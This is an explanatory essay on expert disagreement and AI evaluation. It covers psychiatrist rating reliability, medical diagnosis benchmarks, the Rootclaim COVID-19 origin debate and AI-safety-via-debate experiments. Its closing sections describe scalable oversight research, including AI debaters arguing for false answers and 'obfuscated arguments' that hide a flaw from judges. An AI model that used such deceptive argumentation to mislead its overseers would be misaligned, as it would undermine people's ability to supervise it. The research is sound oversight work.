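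The researchers measured the reliability of the psychiatrists' ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between replies rather than between raters. A value of 1 means that the raters give identical scores, and researchers usually call anything below 0.4 poor. The values ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most over replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD.

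In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest ratings overall, asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help. Psychiatrist C, who gave the lowest ratings overall, stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI often cannot know.

The raters differed most on boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

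Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they were applying different but reasonable clinical frameworks, not because of measurement error. The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, partly because they doubt there is a correct answer for it to reveal. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists had also already practised together, and further sessions might just teach them to conform.

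### Whether better instructions would remove the disagreement

The boundaries ratings are the best evidence for different frameworks, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the instructions left out a rule. If the scale had reserved a 4 or 5 for replies that state they come from an AI, A and C could both have followed it, and most of the gap would probably have disappeared. A rule that counted a suggestion to see a professional as enough would have worked just as well.

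Either rule would make the psychiatrists agree by changing the question they answer. They would report whether a reply contains a certain statement, but could still disagree about whether it should. Whoever wrote the instructions would have decided that for them by choosing A's standard or C's.

Physicians in HealthBench had precise instructions, answering yes or no to specific criteria. Differences in strictness accounted for very little of the variation, yet the physicians still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. The two studies cover different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the view that clear rules mostly remove the constant gap between strict and lenient raters and leave other disagreements in place.

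Some other evidence for frameworks is weak. With three psychiatrists and three frameworks, nobody can tell a framework from a personal habit. The researchers report a negative value for boundaries on a second measure of reliability, and say that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A constant gap between the psychiatrists' scores explains the negative value better, because C gave nearly everything a 2, so C's scores could hardly fall when A's rose. The researchers also argue that C was consistently strict because C gave the highest scores for harm. But the paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale, and in another that a higher harm score means more harm.

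A larger experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could first ask several dozen psychiatrists to describe their approach, then give half of them more detailed rules and have everyone rate some replies twice. If the disagreement is mostly random, psychiatrists will often contradict their own earlier ratings. If the instructions were unclear, the detailed rules will remove most of the disagreement, and few psychiatrists will object to them. If psychiatrists disagree because they use different frameworks, those with the same approach will tend to agree with each other, and many will think the rules are wrong.

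Experts who use different frameworks may also disagree about facts. B worried that a cold or generic reply would make someone close the chat and not try again. Researchers could add C's reminder to a random half of a chatbot's replies and count how many users then contact a helpline. If the reminder drove many suicidal people away, C might drop the requirement. If C still insisted on it because people have a right to know what they are talking to, the remaining disagreement would be about values.

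### Averaging experts who hold different values

Averaging many ratings reduces random errors, but when experts have different values, the average depends on who is on the panel. Suppose psychiatrists like A give a warm reply with no reminder a 5 and a more formal reply with a reminder a 3, while psychiatrists like C give them a 2 and a 4. With two As and one C on the panel, the warm reply wins with an average of 4 to 3.3, but with one A and two Cs, the formal reply wins with an average of 3.7 to 3.

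Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings may be a sensible compromise for a company that must choose how its one chatbot replies, but the average doesn't show which psychiatrist is right. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their framework before they start and keeping the ratings from each framework separate. An AI adjudicator could similarly report that a reply contains no reminder, that psychiatrists like C would reject it for that reason, and that psychiatrists like A would accept it.

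### Comparing a system with the spread of expert opinion

Another approach is to ask whether an AI system disagrees with doctors more than doctors disagree with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) did this in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, using 360 conversations in which a doctor or an AI model questioned someone playing a patient. Seven resident physicians and eight AI models read all the conversations and gave three possible diagnoses for each.

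The main measure is the average agreement between the system and the doctors, divided by the average agreement between pairs of doctors. Suppose doctors A and B give the same diagnosis for 60% of patients, A and C for 50%, and B and C for 40%, an average of 50%. If a system agrees with A on 65% of patients, with B on 55% and with C on 45%, its average is 55% and its ratio is 55 ÷ 50 = 1.1. A ratio above 1 means the system agrees with the doctors more, on average, than they agree with each other.

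An "optimistic" version divides the system's best agreement with any doctor by the worst agreement between two doctors, which here gives 65 ÷ 40 = 1.6. This is a very low bar, since a system that agreed with A on just 41% of patients would pass however rarely it agreed with B and C. Testers can mix the two versions using a hardness setting H between 0 and 1:

[(1 − H) × system's best + H × system's average] ÷ [(1 − H) × doctors' worst + H × doctors' average]

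With H at 0.5, the example gives 60 ÷ 45 = 1.33.

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the eight models on the main measure, with a ratio of 1.15 for its first diagnosis. Llama-405B scored 0.88. Kopanichuk and colleagues suggest that the best models can be more consistent than human experts.

A system can get a ratio of 1.15 just by giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60% of doctors would give a patient one diagnosis and 40% would give another. Two doctors picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A system that always gives the popular diagnosis agrees with a random doctor 60% of the time, so its ratio is 60 ÷ 52, or 1.15, whether that diagnosis is right or wrong.

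As with a score against a panel's answer key, a system can also get a lower ratio for being right when the doctors are wrong, and a higher one for copying their mistakes. A low ratio shows that a system is unusual, but further checking is needed to tell whether it is unusually good or bad.

Kopanichuk and colleagues could have checked this for at least half of their conversations, because in those an expert played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. Instead, they compared the models with the seven doctors. They also used a program to decide whether two diagnoses matched, and it made some mistakes. For example, the paper lists pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, as a match for interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

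### Cases with a published diagnosis

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult cases with their final diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, turned 304 of them into a test. A doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model that has the full case file supplies the answers. If asked for a test the patient never had, the model invents a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

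The researchers compared experienced American and British physicians with several AI models. They also built MAI-DxO, which has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to wasteful tests. The table shows MAI-DxO's results with OpenAI's o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
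| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower cost | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Another copy of o3 judged whether each answer was close enough to the published diagnosis that the patient's treatment would hardly change. Physicians checked 112 of these judgements and disagreed with five, mostly because o3 had been too strict. The published diagnosis is a much better reference standard than a panel's opinion, because a system that is right when most doctors are wrong gets full credit.

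A model may have been trained on the published cases used to test it. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases separate, partly to check for this. *InclusionMed* includes a newer test with 312 cases from the same journal. The test's developers keep it private, but they can't keep the original articles out of the models' training data.

We can also infer less about ordinary practice from these results than the gap between 20% and 85.5% suggests. The physicians were generalists, and in real life they could have sent many of these patients to a specialist. Journals choose hard, instructive cases, while family doctors mostly see common problems, many of which clear up before anyone has a firm diagnosis.

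Every case in the set also ends in a diagnosis, so the test can't show how often a system would suspect a disease in someone who is well. Suppose a disease affects one in 10,000 patients who see their doctor about tiredness. A system that catches every case but suspects the disease in 1% of the other patients will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't settle what to do next. On HealthBench Professional, all ten top models in *InclusionMed* scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. Patients' and doctors' values also matter more in treatment than in diagnosis.

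Researchers could test an AI adjudicator on the journal's cases by finding ones on which two doctors gave different diagnoses and asking it to rule between them. The AI would need to be able to reject both diagnoses, because the patient may well have a third disease, whereas in a disagreement over a yes-or-no question one doctor must be right. For example, if two doctors are each right on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 64% of cases and exactly one will be right on 32%.

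## The origin of COVID-19: a one-off event argued before judges

Microsoft's researchers could mark each diagnosis because every case came with a published answer. Nobody has such an answer for the origin of COVID-19. The pandemic began once, in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and scientists still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or a laboratory.

Two men staked $100,000 each on the origin of COVID-19 and argued it before two judges, who gave a clear verdict in early 2024. The loser still thinks the verdict was wrong, and no test can show whether he is right. The debate is still useful evidence because the people involved wrote down their probabilities, so others can see where they disagreed.

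### The market and the laboratory

The first five confirmed patients were vendors at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, and about half of the first 40 had some link to it. Stalls there sold live raccoon dogs, which can catch and transmit the virus. Slashdot's *Scientists Again Link Covid Pandemic Origin to Wuhan Market Animals* describes a 2024 paper in which traces of the virus clustered in a part of the market that also contained genetic traces of raccoon dogs.

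But Wuhan also has Asia's biggest coronavirus laboratory, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2018 the institute joined a grant proposal to add furin cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. These sites let a human enzyme cut the virus's spike protein, which helps the virus infect airway cells. The COVID-19 virus has one, but none of its known close relatives do. The proposal was not funded, and it assigned the genetic engineering to a university in North Carolina.

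Experts mostly lean towards an animal origin. Good Judgment's superforecasters put its probability at 75%, and a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists produced about the same result. The World Health Organization's advisory group said in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not shared key data.

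US intelligence agencies are split. In June 2023 their director reported that natural and laboratory origins both remained plausible, while five agencies thought natural transmission more likely, according to a BMJ article quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence.

### A $100,000 debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with formal probability. On its challenge page, Rootclaim offers to bet $100,000 on several of its conclusions, including a 94% probability that the virus leaked from a Wuhan laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet. Alexander (2024) describes what followed at length in *Practically-A-Book Review*. He was himself involved in the bet, since he held the stakes and received $1,000 for it.

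The two sides agreed on the judges. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides presented their case and then answered questions for three hours.

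Miller argued that only about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a virus that leaked from a laboratory was very unlikely to show up there first. Wilf replied that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, so an infected visitor could have started a large outbreak there after the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks. Miller answered that cases at the market doubled about every 3.5 days, the same as elsewhere. At that rate, four extra weeks of spread would have meant eight doublings, or 256 times as many cases. Wilf thought the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

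Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the session on genetics. He pointed out that the furin cleavage site looks like a clean insertion of 12 genetic letters into an otherwise familiar virus. Miller replied that the site was an odd version that no engineer had used, and that the institute's published lists contained no virus close enough to build from. Deigin thought the institute might have had samples it hadn't published.

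Both judges sided with Miller. He had estimated beforehand that a smart, unbiased judge would do so with 80% probability. If the judges' errors were independent, there would be a 4% chance (0.2²) that both would decide against him. But their errors were probably correlated, because both watched the same debate. For example, Miller feared he might sleep badly and forget his best arguments, which would have affected both judges.

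### Multiplying the evidence

Rootclaim starts with prior odds, the odds before considering the evidence about this particular outbreak. It then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020), an older version of the analysis, shows every step. It gave an 89% probability to an accidental leak of an engineered virus.

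Rootclaim gave a leak of an engineered virus a prior probability of 0.7% and an ordinary animal origin 78%, because animals have started far more epidemics than laboratories have. It divided the rest between a bioweapon and a natural virus that infected researchers. The prior odds were therefore about 111 to 1 in favour of an animal origin over an engineered leak. The table gives the ratios Rootclaim then applied, with numbers above 1 favouring the leak.

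| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | 20 |
| Early cases at the market, but no natural source of the virus nearby | 1/2 |
| The virus resembles a mixture of two others | 8 |
| The furin cleavage site | 8 |
| The virus was already well adapted to humans | 2 |
| Lax safety at the institute | 2 |
| The institute seemed to distance itself from the virus | 2 |
| China's secretive response | 1.5 |
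| No whistleblower or other direct evidence of a leak | 1/2.4 |

Multiplied together, the ratios come to 3,200, which turns odds of 111 to 1 against the leak into about 29 to 1 in favour.

A single row can change the answer. The third row looks much weaker than it did in 2020, because scientists later found BANAL-52, a natural bat virus that resembles nearly all of the COVID-19 virus. Without that row, the odds in favor of a leak fall to less than 4 to 1. In the second row, Rootclaim counted the market cases and the lack of a nearby source together as a factor of 2 against a leak, while Miller thought the market cases alone were worth a factor of 10,000. Replacing the 2 with 10,000 and leaving every other row unchanged makes the odds more than 170 to 1 against a leak.

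Others have found that the pattern of early cases in and around the market, Miller's best evidence for an animal origin, favours a laboratory leak instead. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, the economist Levin multiplied four ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, to get odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak. The 27 and the 12 both come from that pattern of cases.

### Six people, six answers

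Alexander compared the calculations of both debaters, both judges, himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The odds below come from figures in his follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

| Person | Final odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for an animal |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for an animal |
| Van Treuren (judge) | 320 to 1 for an animal |
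| Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 for an animal |
| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 for an animal |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of more than 10²³. Miller later convinced Alexander that his most extreme figures were not serious. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 to show the result of the calculation with no allowance for human error, and Miller had responded with an even more absurd figure. Excluding Miller's answer, the rest still differ by a factor of about 600,000.

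Neither judge relied mainly on calculation. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before attempting a calculation, and doubted that the method was appropriate. Van Treuren reached the same conclusion by intuition and by calculation, but thought that numbers make reasoning easier to inspect without making it more objective.

### Why the calculation goes wrong

Small errors compound when they all favour the same side. If someone estimates ten likelihood ratios and makes each one twice as favourable to a laboratory origin as it should be, the combined result will be wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to turn even odds into 99.9% confidence. If the same errors went in random directions, many would cancel and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. People who already favour one side are likely to make errors that compound, because they tend to resolve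 every doubtful number in its favour.

Multiplying the probabilities of linked pieces of evidence as if they were independent counts some of the evidence twice. Alexander's example is the odd furin cleavage site. Suppose an engineer had a one in ten chance of choosing its unusual core and a one in 20 chance of adding the extra amino acid in front. Multiplying these gives one in 200. But an engineer who wanted to test unusual sites might well do both. If half of those who chose the core would also add the amino acid, the true figure is one in 20, and simple multiplication exaggerates the evidence against a laboratory origin tenfold.

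Rootclaim addresses this problem in its guide for critics. Its rule is to put linked evidence in one group and judge each group in light of the earlier ones. For example, if a suspect was seen at the scene of a murder, investigators should ask how likely his fingerprints are to be on a weapon found there, given that he was present. This is the right rule, but someone still has to estimate how strongly the items are linked. The institute's conduct and the Chinese government's secrecy have separate rows in the table, although one official order could explain both.

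The hypotheses are also vague. Gelman (2025), in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, considers both this and the choice of what counts as data to be general difficulties with such calculations. "Laboratory leak" could mean that a researcher caught a natural virus from a sample, or that an engineered virus escaped. Suppose a furin cleavage site has a 1% chance of appearing in the natural virus and a 40% chance in the engineered one. Someone who thinks the two kinds of leak are equally likely will put the chance of seeing the site after a leak at about 20%. Someone who thinks a leak is nine times as likely to involve a natural virus will put it at about 5%. They will get different likelihood ratios even though they agree on how likely the site is in each kind of virus.

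There are also several possible animal origins. The physicist Weissman (2026) argues that COVID-19 was already fairly widespread before the first known market cases, and he thinks a laboratory origin is much more probable. But he acknowledges that his criticism of the market theory does not directly apply to other animal origins. If he is right about the market, some of the market theory's probability should go to a laboratory origin and some to an animal origin elsewhere.

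### Wilf's case against the verdict

Wilf objected that his caution had worked against him. He could have claimed that the furin cleavage site had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he used a much less extreme figure to allow for errors in his reasoning. Miller's figure of one in 10,000 for the market included no such allowance. Wilf (2024) argues in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that when the judges couldn't decide who was right, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured whoever had used the more extreme numbers. The judges deny that their calculations decided the verdict.

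His general point about extreme numbers is sound. Suppose Miller is 99% sure of the reasoning behind his one-in-10,000 figure, and that if the reasoning is wrong, there is a 10% chance that a leak would first appear at the market. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in 900, so a 1% doubt makes the evidence 11 times weaker. Alexander agrees but warns against taking this too far. Someone who allowed a 1% chance for each of 100 ways the sun might fail to rise would give tomorrow's sunrise only a 37% chance.

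Wilf also argued that the market evidence is almost worthless. He put the chance that an animal outbreak in Wuhan would first appear at this market below 3%, and thought it overconfident to put the chance that a laboratory leak would first appear there below 1%. On those figures, the evidence favors an animal origin by a factor of about 3 at most. He pointed to cities that had eliminated COVID-19 and then had new outbreaks at seafood markets, with no wild animals involved. In *COVID origins debate*, his reply to Alexander, Wilf (2024) claimed that without the market evidence, Alexander's own numbers would give a laboratory origin a probability of 94%.

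Alexander and Miller replied that infected workers or imported food had started most of those later outbreaks. At Beijing's Xinfadi market, for example, investigators traced the virus to a stall selling imported salmon and found a matching strain on sealed fish from the same supplier. Wilf asked why the outbreaks had started at markets when frozen fish goes to many other places. Alexander noted that some had started at docks and warehouses, and that markets have more people.

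Alexander reduced his own ratio from 10,000 to 500, partly because an animal could have infected people elsewhere in Wuhan and partly because Wilf was so sure of his position. Miller's 10,000 is almost certainly too high, since it rests on the assumption that everyone in the city was equally likely to be the first patient doctors noticed. Wilf's 3 looks too low, because outbreaks that began with infected goods at a market are weak evidence of where cases would first appear after a leak from a laboratory across town. But 500 is only a reasonable guess, and nobody has a good way to improve on it.

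Finally, Wilf complained that live debates favor people with good memories. He had conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. Rootclaim now wants debaters to make most of their arguments in a shared document over about a month. Alexander supports this format but doubts it would have changed the result.

### What an AI judge would do better

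An AI judge would have less trouble with the volume of material. Under Rootclaim's current rules, human judges are not supposed to look up the debaters' sources, and each side is left to catch the other's misquotations. An AI could read every source, and it wouldn't get tired by the third day and be more impressed by a fluent speaker as a result. It could also make the same allowance for error in both sides' numbers, which would address Wilf's first complaint.

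An AI could then repeat the calculation with thousands of different ratios and show which ones change the answer. In *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, Fairfield and Charman propose keeping the prior odds separate from the weight of the evidence about this virus. If an AI did this, readers who disagree about how often laboratories cause epidemics could use the same report.

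An AI system would achieve consistency more easily than accuracy. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in his method and see whether they independently reached similar answers. Five copies of one AI system would probably pass this test, but they would share any mistakes they had learned.

An AI would also have to make the same choices about hypotheses and links between pieces of evidence. Current AI systems can suggest plenty of new hypotheses, although Rootclaim's guide says that only humans can invent them. The AI would still have to assign each one a prior probability, and past epidemics give little guidance on how to do that.

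Missing data would be the hardest problem. Chinese authorities had the market's animals killed before anyone tested its raccoon dogs, so the lack of a positive test is almost no evidence about whether they were infected. An AI that knew this could avoid counting the lack of a positive test against an animal origin, but it couldn't supply the missing test results. It also couldn't read laboratory records that China has never released, and it would have to guess how likely the government would be to withhold them if they were harmless.

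People are already building AI tools to investigate such questions. Rootclaim says its team now works entirely on teaching AI models to reason with probabilities. In 2026, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a contest for ways to investigate hard questions with AI and awarded more than $200,000. The origin of COVID-19 was one of its three test cases. FLF asked the contest's judges to consider whether an entry would help someone reason better and whether it would work on other questions. These criteria are sensible for a research tool, but an entry could meet them and still favour the wrong origin.

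A track record would be better evidence, but it may not be possible to build one. Rootclaim begins its track record page with its conclusion that rebels carried out a 2013 chemical attack in Syria, which it says later evidence confirmed. Alexander found that the confirmation came from a report with some connection to Rootclaim, and that Western governments still blame the Syrian government.

Researchers could instead test an AI on old outbreaks whose origins are now known. In 1979, for example, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later traced the outbreak to a military laboratory. As with old scientific disputes, researchers would have to disguise names and places so that the AI couldn't identify the outbreak and repeat the known answer. The test could expose a system that attributes every outbreak to animals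 or every outbreak to laboratories. But there are far too few such outbreaks to show whether its odds of 500 to 1 are reliable.

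## Experiments in which AI systems argue both sides

Nobody can check whether the judges of the Rootclaim debate picked the right side. Researchers who study debates between AI systems usually avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they know.

In these experiments, two AI systems debate by arguing for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, an AI system that argues for one answer, whether right or wrong.

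### How a judge could settle a question that is too hard to answer

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having AI systems argue both sides of a question as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A judge who could never have found the answer may still be able to tell which of two arguments stands up to criticism. For example, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

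Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether this holds in a particular setting. It could easily fail for some questions. For example, a debater might misdescribe a study in one sentence, and the opponent might need several paragraphs to explain what the study found.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the person leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The person doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater picks the objection most likely to win. But the person relies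 on the debaters to notice what matters, such as the passport.

In theory, a judge can settle very large problems in this way. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count them. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to her false total, at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

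Irving and colleagues generalize this with a result from computer science. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out. With only one AI system, the judge can settle a question q if some answer x passes the check H(q, x). With an opponent, x has to pass H(q, x, y) for every possible reply y, and further rounds add further replies. With enough rounds, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take far too long. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge's final check is right.

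Real debaters and judges make mistakes, and early experiments had mixed results. Debates of one or two turns did not help judges answer questions about a story, but longer debates did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate had little benefit for AI judges who had the same information as the debaters.

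### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have firm views. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to decide whether claims were true. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection in which experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles.

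Each judge gave a first answer and then took part in three rounds with the AI model GPT-4o. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In the comparison, one copy argued for a side the researchers picked at random. The copies could cite relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
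|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. Hearing a single AI adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. As a result, mainstream judges were right 15.2 points more often after a debate than after hearing the adviser, and sceptical judges 4.7 points more often, though the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. When the adviser wrongly contradicted judges who had been right, 60% of the mainstream judges gave up their correct answer, compared with 39% of the sceptics. Perhaps people with mainstream views are quicker to trust an AI that cites journal articles.

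Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 with a debate and 0.335 with a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is arguably too weak a comparison for debate. According to the published figures, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If they had trusted a better adviser to the same extent, they would have been right more often than with debate as long as that adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Most people who ask an AI about COVID-19 probably get a correct answer more often than that.

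Rahman and colleagues also gave the COVID-19 debates to AI judges. Without special instructions, the AI judges were right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as people. When the researchers told them to answer as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs, they were right 78.5% of the time. However, the AI judges may have read about many of these claims during training, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean they judged the arguments well.

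### Ten topics that few people know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered less familiar subjects, with ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics. The study involved 507 people. It was led from the University of Buenos Aires and accepted for the AI conference NeurIPS 2026.

One topic was supersonic aircraft. A judge might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for such aircraft or supported exploratory research. The first answer is correct, but someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second. The researchers made sure that about half of the judges started with a false belief of this kind.

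Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged one debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Guessing could account for about nine points of the 16-point rise, because the judges began below 50% and would have risen to about that level if the debate had confused them all into guessing. The published percentages imply that this part of the study had 92 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy of about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

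Other results from the study make guessing a less likely explanation. Other participants read a debate before discussing it in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. Across these two parts of the study, people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Debate therefore probably helps people on such questions, although they still get many wrong.

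### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. In some runs, they let the judges rely on their own beliefs. In others, they told half of the judges to hold the correct belief about the topic and half to hold the false one, so the judges' accuracy before the debate was close to 50%.

| AI judge | Own beliefs, before and after | Assigned beliefs, before and after |
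|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these changes are too large to put down to chance: the rise for GPT-5.2 with its own beliefs, and the rises for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. Small models could do much worse; Gemma-3-4B, for example, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

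Perfil (2026), an Argentine news outlet, reports these results as evidence for keeping people involved in supervising AI. But people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, while every AI judge in the table, when allowed to use its own beliefs, was right at least 84% of the time before a debate. The AI judges gained less largely because they already knew most of the answers. They would lose this advantage in a dispute between experts, because the training data would contain no agreed answer.

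The runs with assigned beliefs were supposed to deal with this, but they are hard to interpret. Each judge had instructions to answer sincerely from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

### Panels of judges

Several human judges together did better than one. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same kind of debate and combined their answers, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing a debate with each other did not make people more accurate; they were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

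Panels of AI judges gained much less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting made little difference, and discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when the copies had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Panels of seven were no better than panels of three. This is what one would expect if copies of the same model share most of their errors, because each extra copy then adds little evidence.

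Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges that mixed models from different companies. The researchers also gave these judges different invented backgrounds, so the improvement may have come from either the mix of models or the backgrounds.

In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% compared with 17.7% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, which would count against Irving's assumption about lies. A less worrying explanation they offer is that judges assigned a false belief may have held on to it more firmly. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

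### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins the argument about prime numbers because he can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. In 2020 the researchers Barnes and Christiano studied debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, and found that honest debaters sometimes lacked this advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debaters on the wrong side could make long, complicated arguments that their opponents couldn't rebut simply. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

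Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in ten steps, all of which have to be true. Nine are true and one is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, so he knows there must be a bad step. If he challenges one at random, he will pick a true step nine times out of ten and lose. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because a correct one might look exactly the same.

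*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into steps, but Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. Alice must then choose a step whose estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't find one, Bob wins. Otherwise, they debate that step in the same way until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

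In the example, nine of the ten steps are true, but neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob can therefore give each step a probability of 90%. Because that is accurate given what the debaters know, Alice can't expect to gain by challenging any step.

If all ten steps were true and Alice could prove each one, Bob would have difficulty rejecting her conclusion. To reject it, he has to allow for at least one false step, which means lowering the ten probabilities from 100% by a total of 100 percentage points. At least one step would then be at 90% or less, and Alice could prove that step. But if her argument had 1,000 steps, Bob could reach the same total by putting every step at 99.9%. Proving one of those steps would hardly count against him, so Alice could lose with a correct argument.

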